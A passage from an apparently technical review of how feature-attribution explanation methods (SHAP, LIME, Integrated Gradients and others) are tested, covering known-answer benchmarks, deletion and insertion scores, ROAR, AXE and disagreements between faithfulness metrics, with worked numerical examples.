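Tests can also plant features that aren't shortcuts. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that adds a distinctive pattern to one stretch of a background signal and records where it is. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that added artificial lesions to real brain scans, so the images are more realistic and the lesion's location is still known.

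### When a network ignores the intended features

When a test takes its answer from the design of the data, that answer can be wrong, because the trained network may not use the features the designer intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) made images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label. A network trained on them reached 100% accuracy, but further tests showed that it used only the objects at the edge. An explanation that left out the centre would have been faithful to this network but wrong according to the design.

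When an explanation doesn't match the intended answer, researchers can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this the blame problem. An expert who compares a heatmap with medical knowledge has the same difficulty.

In *OpenXAI*, a widely used set of tests for explanation methods, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) tried to solve the problem by designing better data. They point out that if feature C closely tracks feature A, a model can be very accurate using C even though only A determines the label. They therefore generate independent features, arrange the cases in well-separated clusters, and randomly choose which features determine the label in each cluster. They prove that the most accurate model trained on such data will use the intended features.

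Akhavan Rahnama doubts this. In a plot of a network trained on four such clusters, the intended answer for one cluster gives no importance to a feature that the network uses at the nearest decision boundary. This is probably because the network has to identify a case's cluster before applying that cluster's rule, and it may need the supposedly irrelevant features to do so. Also, the theorem covers the most accurate model, which a trained network may only approximate.

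When an explanation doesn't match the known right one, either the explanation method or the trained model could be at fault. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the trained model's own responses, while Zhang and colleagues don't train the network.

### A network built by hand

Zhang and colleagues set every weight of a network by hand. Its task is to find the colour that covers the most pixels in an image, ignoring the background. A computer stores a colour as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so the network first needs a way to recognise a number. It uses the common operation ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The expression

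ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if the whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. To recognise 127, the network computes this for i = 126 and i = 127 and subtracts the second result from the first, which leaves 1 only when x is exactly 127. For an orange with the values (255, 127, 0), it adds the results of three such detectors, subtracts 2, and applies ReLU again. The result is 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and the network chooses the colour with the highest count.

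The right explanation follows from this construction. Every pixel of the chosen colour counts in its favour, every pixel of a competing colour counts against it, and background pixels don't count. Pixels of the same colour count equally. One of the networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so it is structured like a small ordinary image classifier.

The researchers scored each attribution by precision, the share of it that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, how fully it covers those pixels. They combined the two into an F1 score and set the pass mark at 0.5.

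| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | The true background colour as reference | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | Black as reference | Fail |
| LIME | Image divided into regions by SAM, a modern segmentation model | Pass, even with a pass mark of 0.6 |
| LIME | Image divided by Quickshift, an older algorithm | Pass, but fail at 0.6 |
| LIME | Image divided by Felzenszwalb's algorithm, also older | Fail |
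| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | Signs ignored | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Pixels for and against judged separately | Fail on both |
| Grad-CAM | Only pixels in favour, compared with a blurred answer | Pass |

The settings often mattered more than the choice of method. The true background was a very dark grey, (20, 20, 20), which most people could barely distinguish from black. When this grey is the reference, the background pixels are the same in the reference and the actual image, so Integrated Gradients must give them zero attribution. When black is the reference, those pixels differ and can receive nonzero attributions. Some of these attributions may even be accurate, because the researchers gave the network a second mode in which unfamiliar colours produce unpredictable outputs, and black may be one of those colours. Such a failure shows that the user chose the wrong reference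 for the question, not that the method made a mistake.

DeepSHAP's errors are harder to excuse. It found the relevant pixels but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, even though all pixels of one colour have the same effect in this network. If DeepSHAP and another method disagreed about the direction of a feature's effect, that would be a reason to check the direction by changing the feature and running the model again.

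Explanation methods usually come with the claim that they work for a whole class of models, and one failure is enough to refute that claim. When a method passes the test on a network, Zhang and colleagues conclude only that this network isn't a counterexample.

### Coefficients as the right answer

Many researchers prefer a model that is transparent without being artificial. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone can read the coefficients, so *OpenXAI* uses them as the right explanation. Agarwal and colleagues trained such a model on HELOC, a dataset of home loan applicants with 23 features, and explained its predictions for 1,000 applicants.

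| Method | Rank correlation with the coefficients |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 |
| SHAP | 0.291 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 |
| Random numbers | 0.002 |

The table mostly separates methods that report slopes from methods that report contributions, and the coefficients used as the right answers are slopes. A bank could therefore mistake SHAP's low score for a reason to drop it. Integrated Gradients appears to be an exception, but its perfect score suggests that *OpenXAI* left out the usual multiplication by the feature's distance from the reference input.

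Rawal and colleagues make two objections to comparisons of this kind. The first is that the comparisons use rankings and signs, which ignore the sizes of the numbers. Suppose a model has coefficients 0.7 and 0.3, and an explanation reports exactly those numbers. The explanation gets full marks. It would still get full marks if the model's coefficients changed to 0.99 and 0.01, because the first feature would still rank above the second and both signs would still be positive. But the first coefficient would now be 99 times the second, instead of a little over twice. An applicant who acted on the old explanation could spend months improving the second feature, which hardly affects the score.

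This objection applies to the measure, not to testing against a known answer. Cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists of numbers, falls from 1 to 0.92 when the model changes. Researchers use rankings partly because different methods report in different units, but cosine similarity also removes differences in overall scale.

The second objection is that the coefficients are the same for every input, so the test favours methods that give every applicant the same explanation. Rawal and colleagues think an explanation of one prediction should depend on the person, and they propose a score that doesn't require knowing the right explanation. Whether they are right about coefficients depends on whether the user wants slopes, which are the same for everyone in a linear sum, or contributions, which vary from person to person.

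Slopes and contributions can rank the features in opposite orders even in a simple linear model. For example, let f = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. The input (1, 5) gives an output of 2.2. Suppose the average input is (3, 4).

| Right answer according to | Rule | x₁ | x₂ | More important feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenXAI* | Coefficient | 0.7 | 0.3 | x₁ |
| Akhavan Rahnama | Coefficient times value | 0.7 | 1.5 | x₂ |
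| *AGOP-IxG* | Coefficient times distance from the average | −1.4 | 0.3 | x₁, with the opposite sign |

The second row compares the input with zero, and x₂ overtakes x₁ because its value is five times as large. The third row compares the input with the average person, who has a higher x₁. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces a new gradient method for tabular data, uses this third rule for its linear test but drops the signs and rescales the numbers into shares. Each rule is correct for its own comparison, and a benchmark built on one rule will mark accurate methods that follow another as wrong. Even a fully known linear model therefore has no single right explanation.

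Exact Shapley values are another possible standard, but they also favour some methods over others. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) generated data from known distributions so that they could calculate the true values. On a neural network with moderately correlated features, SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features, had a correlation of 0.93 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for ordinary SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. SHAPR did better than ordinary SHAP partly because the true values were conditional Shapley values, which SHAPR estimates and ordinary SHAP does not. LIME doesn't try to estimate Shapley values of any kind.

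### Features that help without being related to the outcome

Researchers sometimes agree on what a model computes but disagree about whether a feature belongs in the explanation. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to adjust for age to determine whether a patient's pressure is too high. Age improves the prediction, even though age alone doesn't indicate who is ill. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

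In an invented version, normal blood pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the risk depends only on the excess above normal. The model computes

risk score = blood pressure − 100 − age/2.

A 60-year-old with a pressure of 140 and a 30-year-old with a pressure of 125 both have an excess of 10 and therefore the same risk. Relative to an average patient, who is 45 and has a pressure of 122.5, the 60-year-old's blood pressure contributes +17.5 and age contributes −7.5, which add up to 10. A doctor who saw the −7.5 might conclude that being older protects against the disease, or reject the explanation as absurd.

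Suppressors can have large weights. In one example from Haufe and colleagues, the first feature is informative but noisy, and the second, the suppressor, contains only noise that correlates with the noise in the first. The best linear model gives the second feature a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the first one's, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ measure the spread of the noise in each feature. With the spreads used in the paper and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor gets slightly more weight in absolute value than the informative feature, even though it is unrelated to the outcome.

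Haufe and colleagues propose that, at minimum, an explanation method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically related to the outcome. They call this the statistical association property. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all violate it. The researchers conclude that these methods can't reliably do what people use them for, such as finding causes of a disease or checking a model against expert knowledge.

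One can reply that an explanation of a model should include whatever the model uses. Changing the 60-year-old's age to 30 while leaving the blood pressure at 140 raises the score from 10 to 25, so this model responds to age. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they recommend attributions that are "true to the model" for explaining a loan denial and "true to the data" for finding which genes affect the response to a drug.

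Haufe and colleagues answer that "uses age" is ambiguous. Among real patients, normal pressure rises with age, so the two effects cancel and the score doesn't depend on age. The same ambiguity affects discrimination audits. Suppose women score lower than men on a hiring test for reasons unrelated to the job. A model that adds points for women may be correcting for that difference, but an auditor who saw only that sex was important could mistake the correction for bias.

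Both sides are right about their own question. The reply works for a user who wants to know how the model responds to its inputs, but not for a scientist looking for risk factors. Known-answer tests built around these two questions can therefore rank methods in opposite orders. Pattern, a method that relates the model to each feature separately, gives a suppressor such as age an attribution of zero. It would pass a test based on statistical association, which SHAP would fail. But that zero would be wrong in a test like that of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which changes one input and holds the others fixed.

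### From small models to large ones

Even a fair test may not predict how a method performs on the models people use. The tabular test from 2026 has three features, the shapes lack the variety of natural scenes, and AttributionLab's tests include no transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Akhavan Rahnama doubts that a method that correctly explains a logistic regression will also correctly explain a complex model. Haufe and colleagues accept that no set of benchmarks can cover every realistic situation, and they value benchmarks mainly for exposing failures.

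That defence is sound but limited. If a method gets signs wrong in a network that only counts colours, nobody should trust its signs in a larger network without checking. But small tests are less useful for choosing between two methods, because the rankings don't carry over well even from one small test to another. In the work of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, LIME came last on tabular data and second on time series.

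Tests on more realistic data add a little evidence. Liu and colleagues imitated a real wine dataset, copying the correlations between its 11 features and labelling the artificial wines with a model fitted to the real ones. The correlations with the true Shapley values were 0.95 for SHAPR, 0.83 for SHAP and 0.75 for LIME. The methods ranked in the same order on purely artificial data, with similar correlations. However, the model was a decision tree, so these results are not evidence about large models.

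Researchers often want to explain a language model's internal workings rather than the importance of each input word, so they look for a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task. Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights, so the right explanation is known. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to follow a circuit chosen in advance, which gives them more natural weights than Tracr's.

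*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding circuits and methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. The best circuit finders were attribution methods and methods that learn which components they can switch off. For finding variables, methods trained with labelled examples did best. Sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for splitting a network's activity into separate concepts, did no better than the network's ordinary dimensions.

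The test for variables starts with a prediction about what the model will do. In a hypothetical example, a model adds 17 and 25, and a method picks out part of the model's activity as the "1" carried to the tens column. Researchers replace that part with the corresponding activity from a sum that carries nothing. If the method is right, the answer should drop from 42 to 32. If it stays at 42, the blame problem returns, because the method may have found the wrong place or the model may add numbers without carrying.

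The competition reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used the same benchmark. Entrants improved their circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. The organisers measured how well circuits of different sizes reproduced the full model's behaviour, without comparing them to a known circuit, so a circuit could score highly without being the one the model normally uses.

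## Can an explanation be scored when the right one is unknown?

For most models in use, nobody knows the right explanation, so researchers compute an evaluation score from only the model and the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* collected 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations and sorted their scores into 41 groups. Researchers compute most of the scores meant to measure faithfulness either by changing the features that an explanation marks as important and recording how the output responds, or by checking whether the explanation helps to predict the output.

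### Deleting the important features

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the two best-known scores that work by changing the input. They wanted a test that did not depend on people's expectations about where a network should look.

Their **deletion** score removes the features one after another, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the output after each step. **Insertion** starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order. For an input x with d features,

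Deletion = Σ f(x without its i most important features),

Insertion = Σ f(x with only its i most important features),

where i runs from 1 to d. Petsiuk and colleagues plot the outputs as a curve and measure the area under it, which is nearly the same thing. If the explanation is good, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are best.

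The linear model from the previous section, f = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, outputs 2.2 at the input (1, 5). As before, slopes rank x₁ first, and contributions relative to zero rank x₂ first. The table gives the deletion score of both rankings for two ways of removing a feature.

| How a feature is removed | Ranking | Output after one removal | Output after both | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | x₁ first (slopes) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
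| Set to 0 | x₂ first (contributions) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Lowered by 1 | x₁ first (slopes) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Lowered by 1 | x₂ first (contributions) | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

Contributions score better than slopes if removing a feature means setting it to 0, but worse if it means lowering it by 1. The model, the input and the two explanations are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the choice of replacement.

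In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for linear models. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible deletion score when the replacement is zero. They also claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do so when the replacement is random noise. Their proof of this second claim has a slip. It adds noise between 0 and 1, which raises the output wherever a weight is positive and so would reward the reverse ranking. The claim holds if the noise is subtracted, as in the last two rows of the table. It also agrees with Han and colleagues' life-expectancy experiment, in which zeros and noise favoured different methods.

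### Other scores that change the input

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a set of tests for language models, introduced two scores for explanations that highlight part of a text. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls without the highlighted words, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when the model gets only those words. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) applies both scores to the k features that an attribution ranks highest. The table adds four other scores that researchers often use.

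| Score | How to compute it | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x without the highlighted features) | High |
| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(the highlighted features alone) | Low |
| Prediction gap on important features | Average size of f(x) − f(x′), where x′ has noise added to the n most important features | High |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | The same, with noise added to the n least important features | Low |
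| Infidelity | Average of (Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])², where I is a random change to the input | Low |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation between the summed attributions of a random group of features and the fall in output when averages replace that group | High |

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is negative, and an explanation highlights the phrase "a complete waste of time". If the model's confidence is 35% without the phrase and 80% with the phrase alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10, both good scores. But if the reviewer repeats the verdict in other words, confidence might be 88% without the phrase. Comprehensiveness would then be only 0.02, although the model may well be using the phrase.

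Infidelity is the only score in the table that requires attributions to predict the exact change in output. In the linear example, lowering x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 0.3. Using the slope as the attribution predicts this exactly. Using the contribution predicts a fall of 1.5, which gives a squared error of 1.44. The contribution is penalized even though it correctly answers a different question.

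### Inputs the model has never seen

All these scores come from running the model on altered inputs, so the output may fall only because the model handles unfamiliar inputs badly, a weakness that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues noted.

Petsiuk and colleagues knew of this problem. They noticed that an oval patch of a photograph on a blank background might lead a network to report a balloon, so they started insertion from a blurred image instead. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good network can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

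Picard and colleagues measured how much the problem matters. They used more than a dozen methods to explain the predictions of a ResNet-50, a common image network. They then computed the deletion and insertion scores with 11 replacements, such as noise, black, the average colour and shuffled pixels. They measured how unfamiliar an altered image was by its distance, in the network's internal representation, from the nearest ordinary image.

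The deletion ranking changed a lot depending on the replacement used. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images. Picard and colleagues suspect that insertion mainly rewards whichever method makes the image recognisable to the network soonest. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from the early steps, when the image is still largely intact.

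They also found that no existing replacement solves the problem, because those that removed the most information produced the strangest images. The network often predicted a class with confidence even when the image consisted entirely of the replacement. Filling the gap with a realistic image generator can put back what was removed. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generator will probably replace the snow with more snow, so the output won't fall and the snow will be scored as unimportant. Picard and colleagues propose using an image computed from the network itself, which brings the activity feeding its last layer to zero. This gave a better compromise than the other replacements, but the image differs for every network.

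The scores can depend so heavily on unfamiliar inputs that they are a poor guide to the model's behaviour on ordinary ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed this by adding a detector for altered texts to a model and changing the model's behaviour when the detector found one. On reports of medical trials, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. But the comprehensiveness score for highlights based on attention, the weights a network gives to each word, rose from 0.13 to 0.61. Randomly chosen words went from a lower score, 0.05, to a higher one, 0.65.

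### Remove and Retrain

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR) in 2018 to distinguish two reasons a network might do worse when pixels are removed: the images have lost useful information, or the network hasn't seen images like them. For each training and test image, the researcher removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, say the top 30%. They then train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The new network has seen many images with missing pixels, so if it does badly, the removed pixels probably carried useful information. The researcher repeats the procedure with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

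The problem with Remove and Retrain is that it tests a new network instead of the original. In the hypothetical X-rays described earlier, every image with a tumour also has a small cross. If the original network looks only at the cross, a faithful explanation highlights the cross, and the researcher removes it from every image. A new network trained on these images has to learn what tumours look like, and it might be nearly as accurate as the original. The small loss of accuracy would suggest that the cross was unimportant, although it was the only thing the original network used. Remove and Retrain therefore measures whether the remaining data can make up for what was removed, which is closer to ground truth about the data than about the model.

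The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the missing pixels leave a grey hole in the shape of a bird, the retrained network can recognise the bird by the hole. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises later attempts to repair the test. One of them, ROAD, demonstrated this leak and estimates the missing pixels instead of retraining the network. ROAD therefore tests the original network, but the result again depends on how one chooses the replacement pixels.

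### Scores that favour similar methods

A score tends to favour methods that alter inputs in the same way it does. RISE dims pixels towards zero, and the deletion score that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed with it also sets pixels to a constant. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that zeroes features and records the effect should in theory get the best possible deletion and insertion scores, because it measures the same effect directly. This isn't quite true when features interact. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, zeroing one at a time has no effect, and the method would rank both words last.

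*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method to score well on the deletion and insertion metrics, so a good score on them mostly shows that the training worked.

Rawal and colleagues give a general argument about scores that measure how well an attribution, used as a linear model, predicts the output on altered copies of the input. For any such score, one can define an explanation method that picks the attribution with the best score, and no other method can beat it. Choosing the score therefore amounts to choosing a method, and the method depends on the altered copies, much as in Han and colleagues' account. Random noise gives a form of LIME, for example, and switching features on and off gives SHAP.

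They also apply the argument to prediction gaps, but it fits infidelity better, because a prediction gap uses only the ranking of the features and doesn't measure whether the attributions predict the size of a change.

A score's built-in preference isn't always a fault, because evaluators can choose to test the changes that matter to users, as they can in prediction tests on people. The problem is treating the score as neutral before anyone has decided what the explanation is for.

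### AXE: predicting the output from similar cases

Rawal and colleagues designed a score called AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation) that avoids altered inputs entirely. They draw on user studies suggesting that an explanation is useful if it helps people predict what the model will do. In place of a person, AXE uses a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the output for one case from the outputs for similar cases:

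1. Take one case and its explanation, and pick the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are most similar on those n features, ignoring all other features.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Check whether the prediction matches the model's actual output.
5. Repeat this for every case, using the features from that case's own explanation. The score is the share of correct predictions.

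The target is always the model's output, even when it differs from the true outcome. One can avoid choosing n by computing the score for every possible n and taking the area under the resulting curve.

In the diabetes example at the start, with n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. Rawal and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the most useful of the four for predicting the model. But the score is the share of the five neighbours with the same predicted class as the patient, so SHAP beat Integrated Gradients by one neighbour. AXE also ignores signs, so it can't settle whether BMI counted for or against the diagnosis, which is what the two methods disagreed about.

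### Three principles and a comparison with earlier scores

AXE follows from three principles for judging explanations:

- **Local contextualisation:** the best explanation should be able to change from one case to another.
- **Model relativism:** it should be able to change when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data.

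Rawal and colleagues judge that comparing an explanation's rankings and signs with a model's coefficients violates the first two principles, that prediction gaps violate the third, and that AXE satisfies all three.

An example with four clusters of points, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), shows the trouble with prediction gaps. The model outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, so only x₁ matters. At (2, 2), a little noise never takes x₁ below zero, so the prediction gap is 0 for both x₁ and x₂ and doesn't distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one. With enough noise, the gap for x₁ becomes positive, but many of the altered points then fall outside the clusters. AXE gave a score close to 1 to the explanation that named x₁ and about 0.5 to the one that named x₂, for any number of neighbours up to 10,000.

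The example suits AXE, because x₁ and x₂ are unrelated across the four clusters. It also makes the prediction gap look worse than it often is, since this model's output jumps from 0 to 1. When a model outputs a probability, even a little noise usually changes the output somewhat.

Rawal and colleagues then compared AXE with eight earlier scores on four tabular datasets, including COMPAS and German credit. They used two kinds of model and seven sources of attributions, one of which generated random numbers. A useful score should clearly separate the random numbers from the real methods. None of the earlier scores did so reliably, and the prediction gaps ranked the random numbers particularly highly. AXE gave broadly similar results with one, three, five or nine neighbours. It also did well in a test with deliberately misleading explanations.

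### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer proposed another way to test whether explanations help predict a model. They turn a method's explanations into a predictor and measure how closely that predictor reproduces the model on new data. Unlike AXE, this test uses the sizes and signs of the attributions.

For SHAP, they first compute attributions for many cases in the training data. For each feature, they sort the cases by the feature's value, divide them into 20 groups of about equal size, and average the attributions in each group. Joining up the averages gives a curve cⱼ that shows the feature's typical contribution at each value. The predictor for a new case is

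g(x) = α₀ + c₁(x₁) + … + c_d(x_d),

where α₀ is a constant that sets the overall level. Nothing else is fitted to the model, so a good result has to come from the explanations. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the model's average output. A perfect copy of the model scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

LIME's slopes are first converted to contributions, which then go through the same steps. The study also includes two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows, for each value of a feature, the average prediction when every case is given that value. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the effects of small changes in a feature, measuring each change only on cases that already have similar values of that feature.

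The table shows the average R² on 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. For the third column, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve as a check, so the same numbers were matched to the wrong feature values. For the last column, they multiplied each curve by the factor that best fitted the model.

| Method | Original curves | Shuffled curves | Rescaled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
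| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

SHAP came first and LIME last. Rescaling closed most of the gap, so LIME's curves seem to have had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the scale error to the penalty in LIME's fitting procedure, which shrinks its coefficients. The smoothing step doesn't explain SHAP's lead, because applying the same smoothing directly to the model's outputs, without any explanation method, gave only 0.781 after rescaling.

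On each of five artificial datasets with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP, by 0.005 on average. On the real data, it did better by 0.096. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking depends entirely on whether features are correlated. The results fit their theory, but "entirely" is probably too strong, because real datasets also differ from artificial ones in other ways.

The researchers also damaged explanations by known amounts and recorded how often each score correctly rated the intact version higher. Faithfulness correlation was right 98.0% of the time and the researchers' own score 96.7%, a difference too small to show which is better. Infidelity was right 73.8% of the time overall, but only 34.7% of the time when the damage consisted of shuffling. Two scores that measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features were right only about a third of the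 time. Such concentration can make an explanation easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### A poor explanation or a model that doesn't add up

A low R² can mean that the explanation is poor, or that no sum of separate feature effects could describe the model well. Selbæk and Hammer distinguish these cases by estimating the model's additive share, which is the fraction of the variation in its output that such a sum could reproduce. They prove that when features are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives the best possible sum, so its R² equals the additive share.

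Suppose an explanation scores 0.55. If the model's additive share is 0.60, the explanation conveys nearly everything that a sum of feature effects could, so looking for a better additive method is hardly worthwhile. If the additive share is 0.95, the explanation is poor because a sum of feature effects could convey much more.

The share can be zero. Let f = x₁ × x₂, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Whether x₁ is 1 or −1, the output is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so x₁ has no effect on average. The same is true of x₂. Both PDP curves are therefore flat, and no other pair of curves could do better.

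The product model also shows a limit of the test. SHAP correctly gives each feature 0.5 at (1, 1), where the output is 1, and −0.5 at (1, −1), where the output is −1. But the curve for x₁ averages these two values, so SHAP also scores 0. Each individual explanation adds up exactly to its prediction, and the information is lost only when one averages over people. A score based on averages could therefore give little help to a lender choosing between two explanations for one applicant.

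The additive share is a true upper limit only when the features are independent. On the real data, 48% of the results for methods other than PDP exceeded it. Selbæk and Hammer suggest rescaling the PDP curves and treating a gain in R² as a warning sign. Rescaling brought almost no gain when the features were independent. When the features had a correlation of 0.85, it raised R² by 59% for a neural network but by only 4% for a random forest.

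### A feature the model ignores

Correlated features cause a more basic problem for both AXE and the induced predictor. Suppose a lender has 20 applicants, ten with high incomes and ten with low incomes. Its model approves everyone with a high income and rejects everyone else. The data also record whether each applicant lives in the north or south of the city. The model ignores this, but nine of the ten high earners live in the north and nine of the ten low earners live in the south.

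Suppose an explanation method names district as the only important feature. With n = 1 and k = 10, AXE counts the ten people in an applicant's district, including the applicant, as the applicant's neighbours. In the north, the model approved nine of the ten, so AXE predicts approval for all ten and is right about nine. In the south, it predicts rejection for all ten and is again right about nine. The explanation scores 18/20, or 0.90, even though the model never uses district.

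For the induced predictor, suppose the explanation assigns +0.5 to the north and −0.5 to the south. With a constant of 0.5, the predictor predicts 1 for the north and 0 for the south, and it's wrong about the same two people. Its R² on new applicants with the same pattern is 0.60. The next table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger correlations. Its last column shows the average change in the output from switching the named feature to its other value.

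| Feature named | Applicants whose district matches their income | AXE | R² of the induced predictor | Change in output after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any number | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| District | 10 of 20 (unrelated) | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| District | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| District | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The ignored feature gets more credit as the correlation rises, and in the last row neither score distinguishes the false explanation from the true one. An applicant who believed the false explanation might move to the north, and the model would reject them again.

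In this example income never scores lower than district, but a false explanation can also score higher than a true one. Suppose another model approves applicants who pass at least two of three checks, on income, savings and employment. There are 40 applicants, five for each combination of results, and district matches the model's decision for 36 of them. With n = 1 and k = 20, an explanation that names income scores 0.75, because income alone predicts the decision for only 30 applicants. One that names district scores 0.90, although the model ignores district. With n = 3 and k = 5, an explanation that names all three checks would get full marks, but someone who didn't know how the model decides wouldn't know to choose those settings.

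AXE can also miss a feature that the model uses. The earlier disease model used age, but its risk score was unrelated to age among real patients, so AXE with n = 1 would treat age as worthless.

Both scores therefore measure how well an explanation helps predict the model's decisions on data like the existing data. They don't measure faithfulness, because a feature can help predict a decision without playing any part in it.

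The conflict is already in the three principles. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) say that explanations should differ between models that make similar predictions by different mechanisms, and that a score should ignore differences that appear only on inputs unlike the data. If district and income always match in the data, a model that uses income and a model that uses district have different mechanisms, but they behave differently only for people whose district and income don't match. AXE uses only the data and the model's outputs, so it must give any explanation the same score for both models.

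The two models would treat people differently as soon as high earners moved to the south. If the difference never shows up in real cases, ignoring it would be reasonable as long as the city stays the same. A regulator asking whether the lender discriminates by district would also want to know which model the lender has.

Selbæk and Hammer's own results may include a case where the score missed a difference between explanations. They compared the interventional version of TreeSHAP with the one that follows correlations, and the average R² differed by 0.0004. This supports their view that the choice of version doesn't explain SHAP's lead. But either the two versions gave almost the same attributions on these datasets, or the score couldn't detect differences in how they divided the credit.

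Switching an applicant's district and running the model again shows that district has no effect. But if district and income always match in the data, this test requires running the model on a kind of applicant absent from the data, which AXE was designed to avoid. When there are exceptions, as in the lender's first table of 20 people, the model's decisions about the high earner in the south and the low earner in the north already show that its decisions depend on income, but a score that averages over all 20 people gives those two only a tenth of the weight.

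## What if the scores disagree too, and does combining methods help?

Anyone who uses an evaluation score to choose between explanations must first choose a score, and the scores conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small model for which a different explanation does best on each of three common scores.

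The model has four features, and removing one sets it to zero. The output is 0 if fewer than two features are present. Otherwise it depends on which ones remain:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except 1 | 8 |
| All except 2 | 17 |
| All except 3 | 18 |
| All except 4 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so the conflict isn't due to odd model behavior. Infidelity, in the version used here, removes one feature at a time and compares that feature's attribution with the fall in output. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest attributions. For explanation B in the next table, these are features 2 and 3. Keeping only those two lowers the output from 20 to 7, so sufficiency is 13. Removing them leaves features 1 and 4, with an output of 5, so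 comprehensiveness is 15.

| Explanation | Attributions of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is best) | Sufficiency (low is best) | Comprehensiveness (high is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

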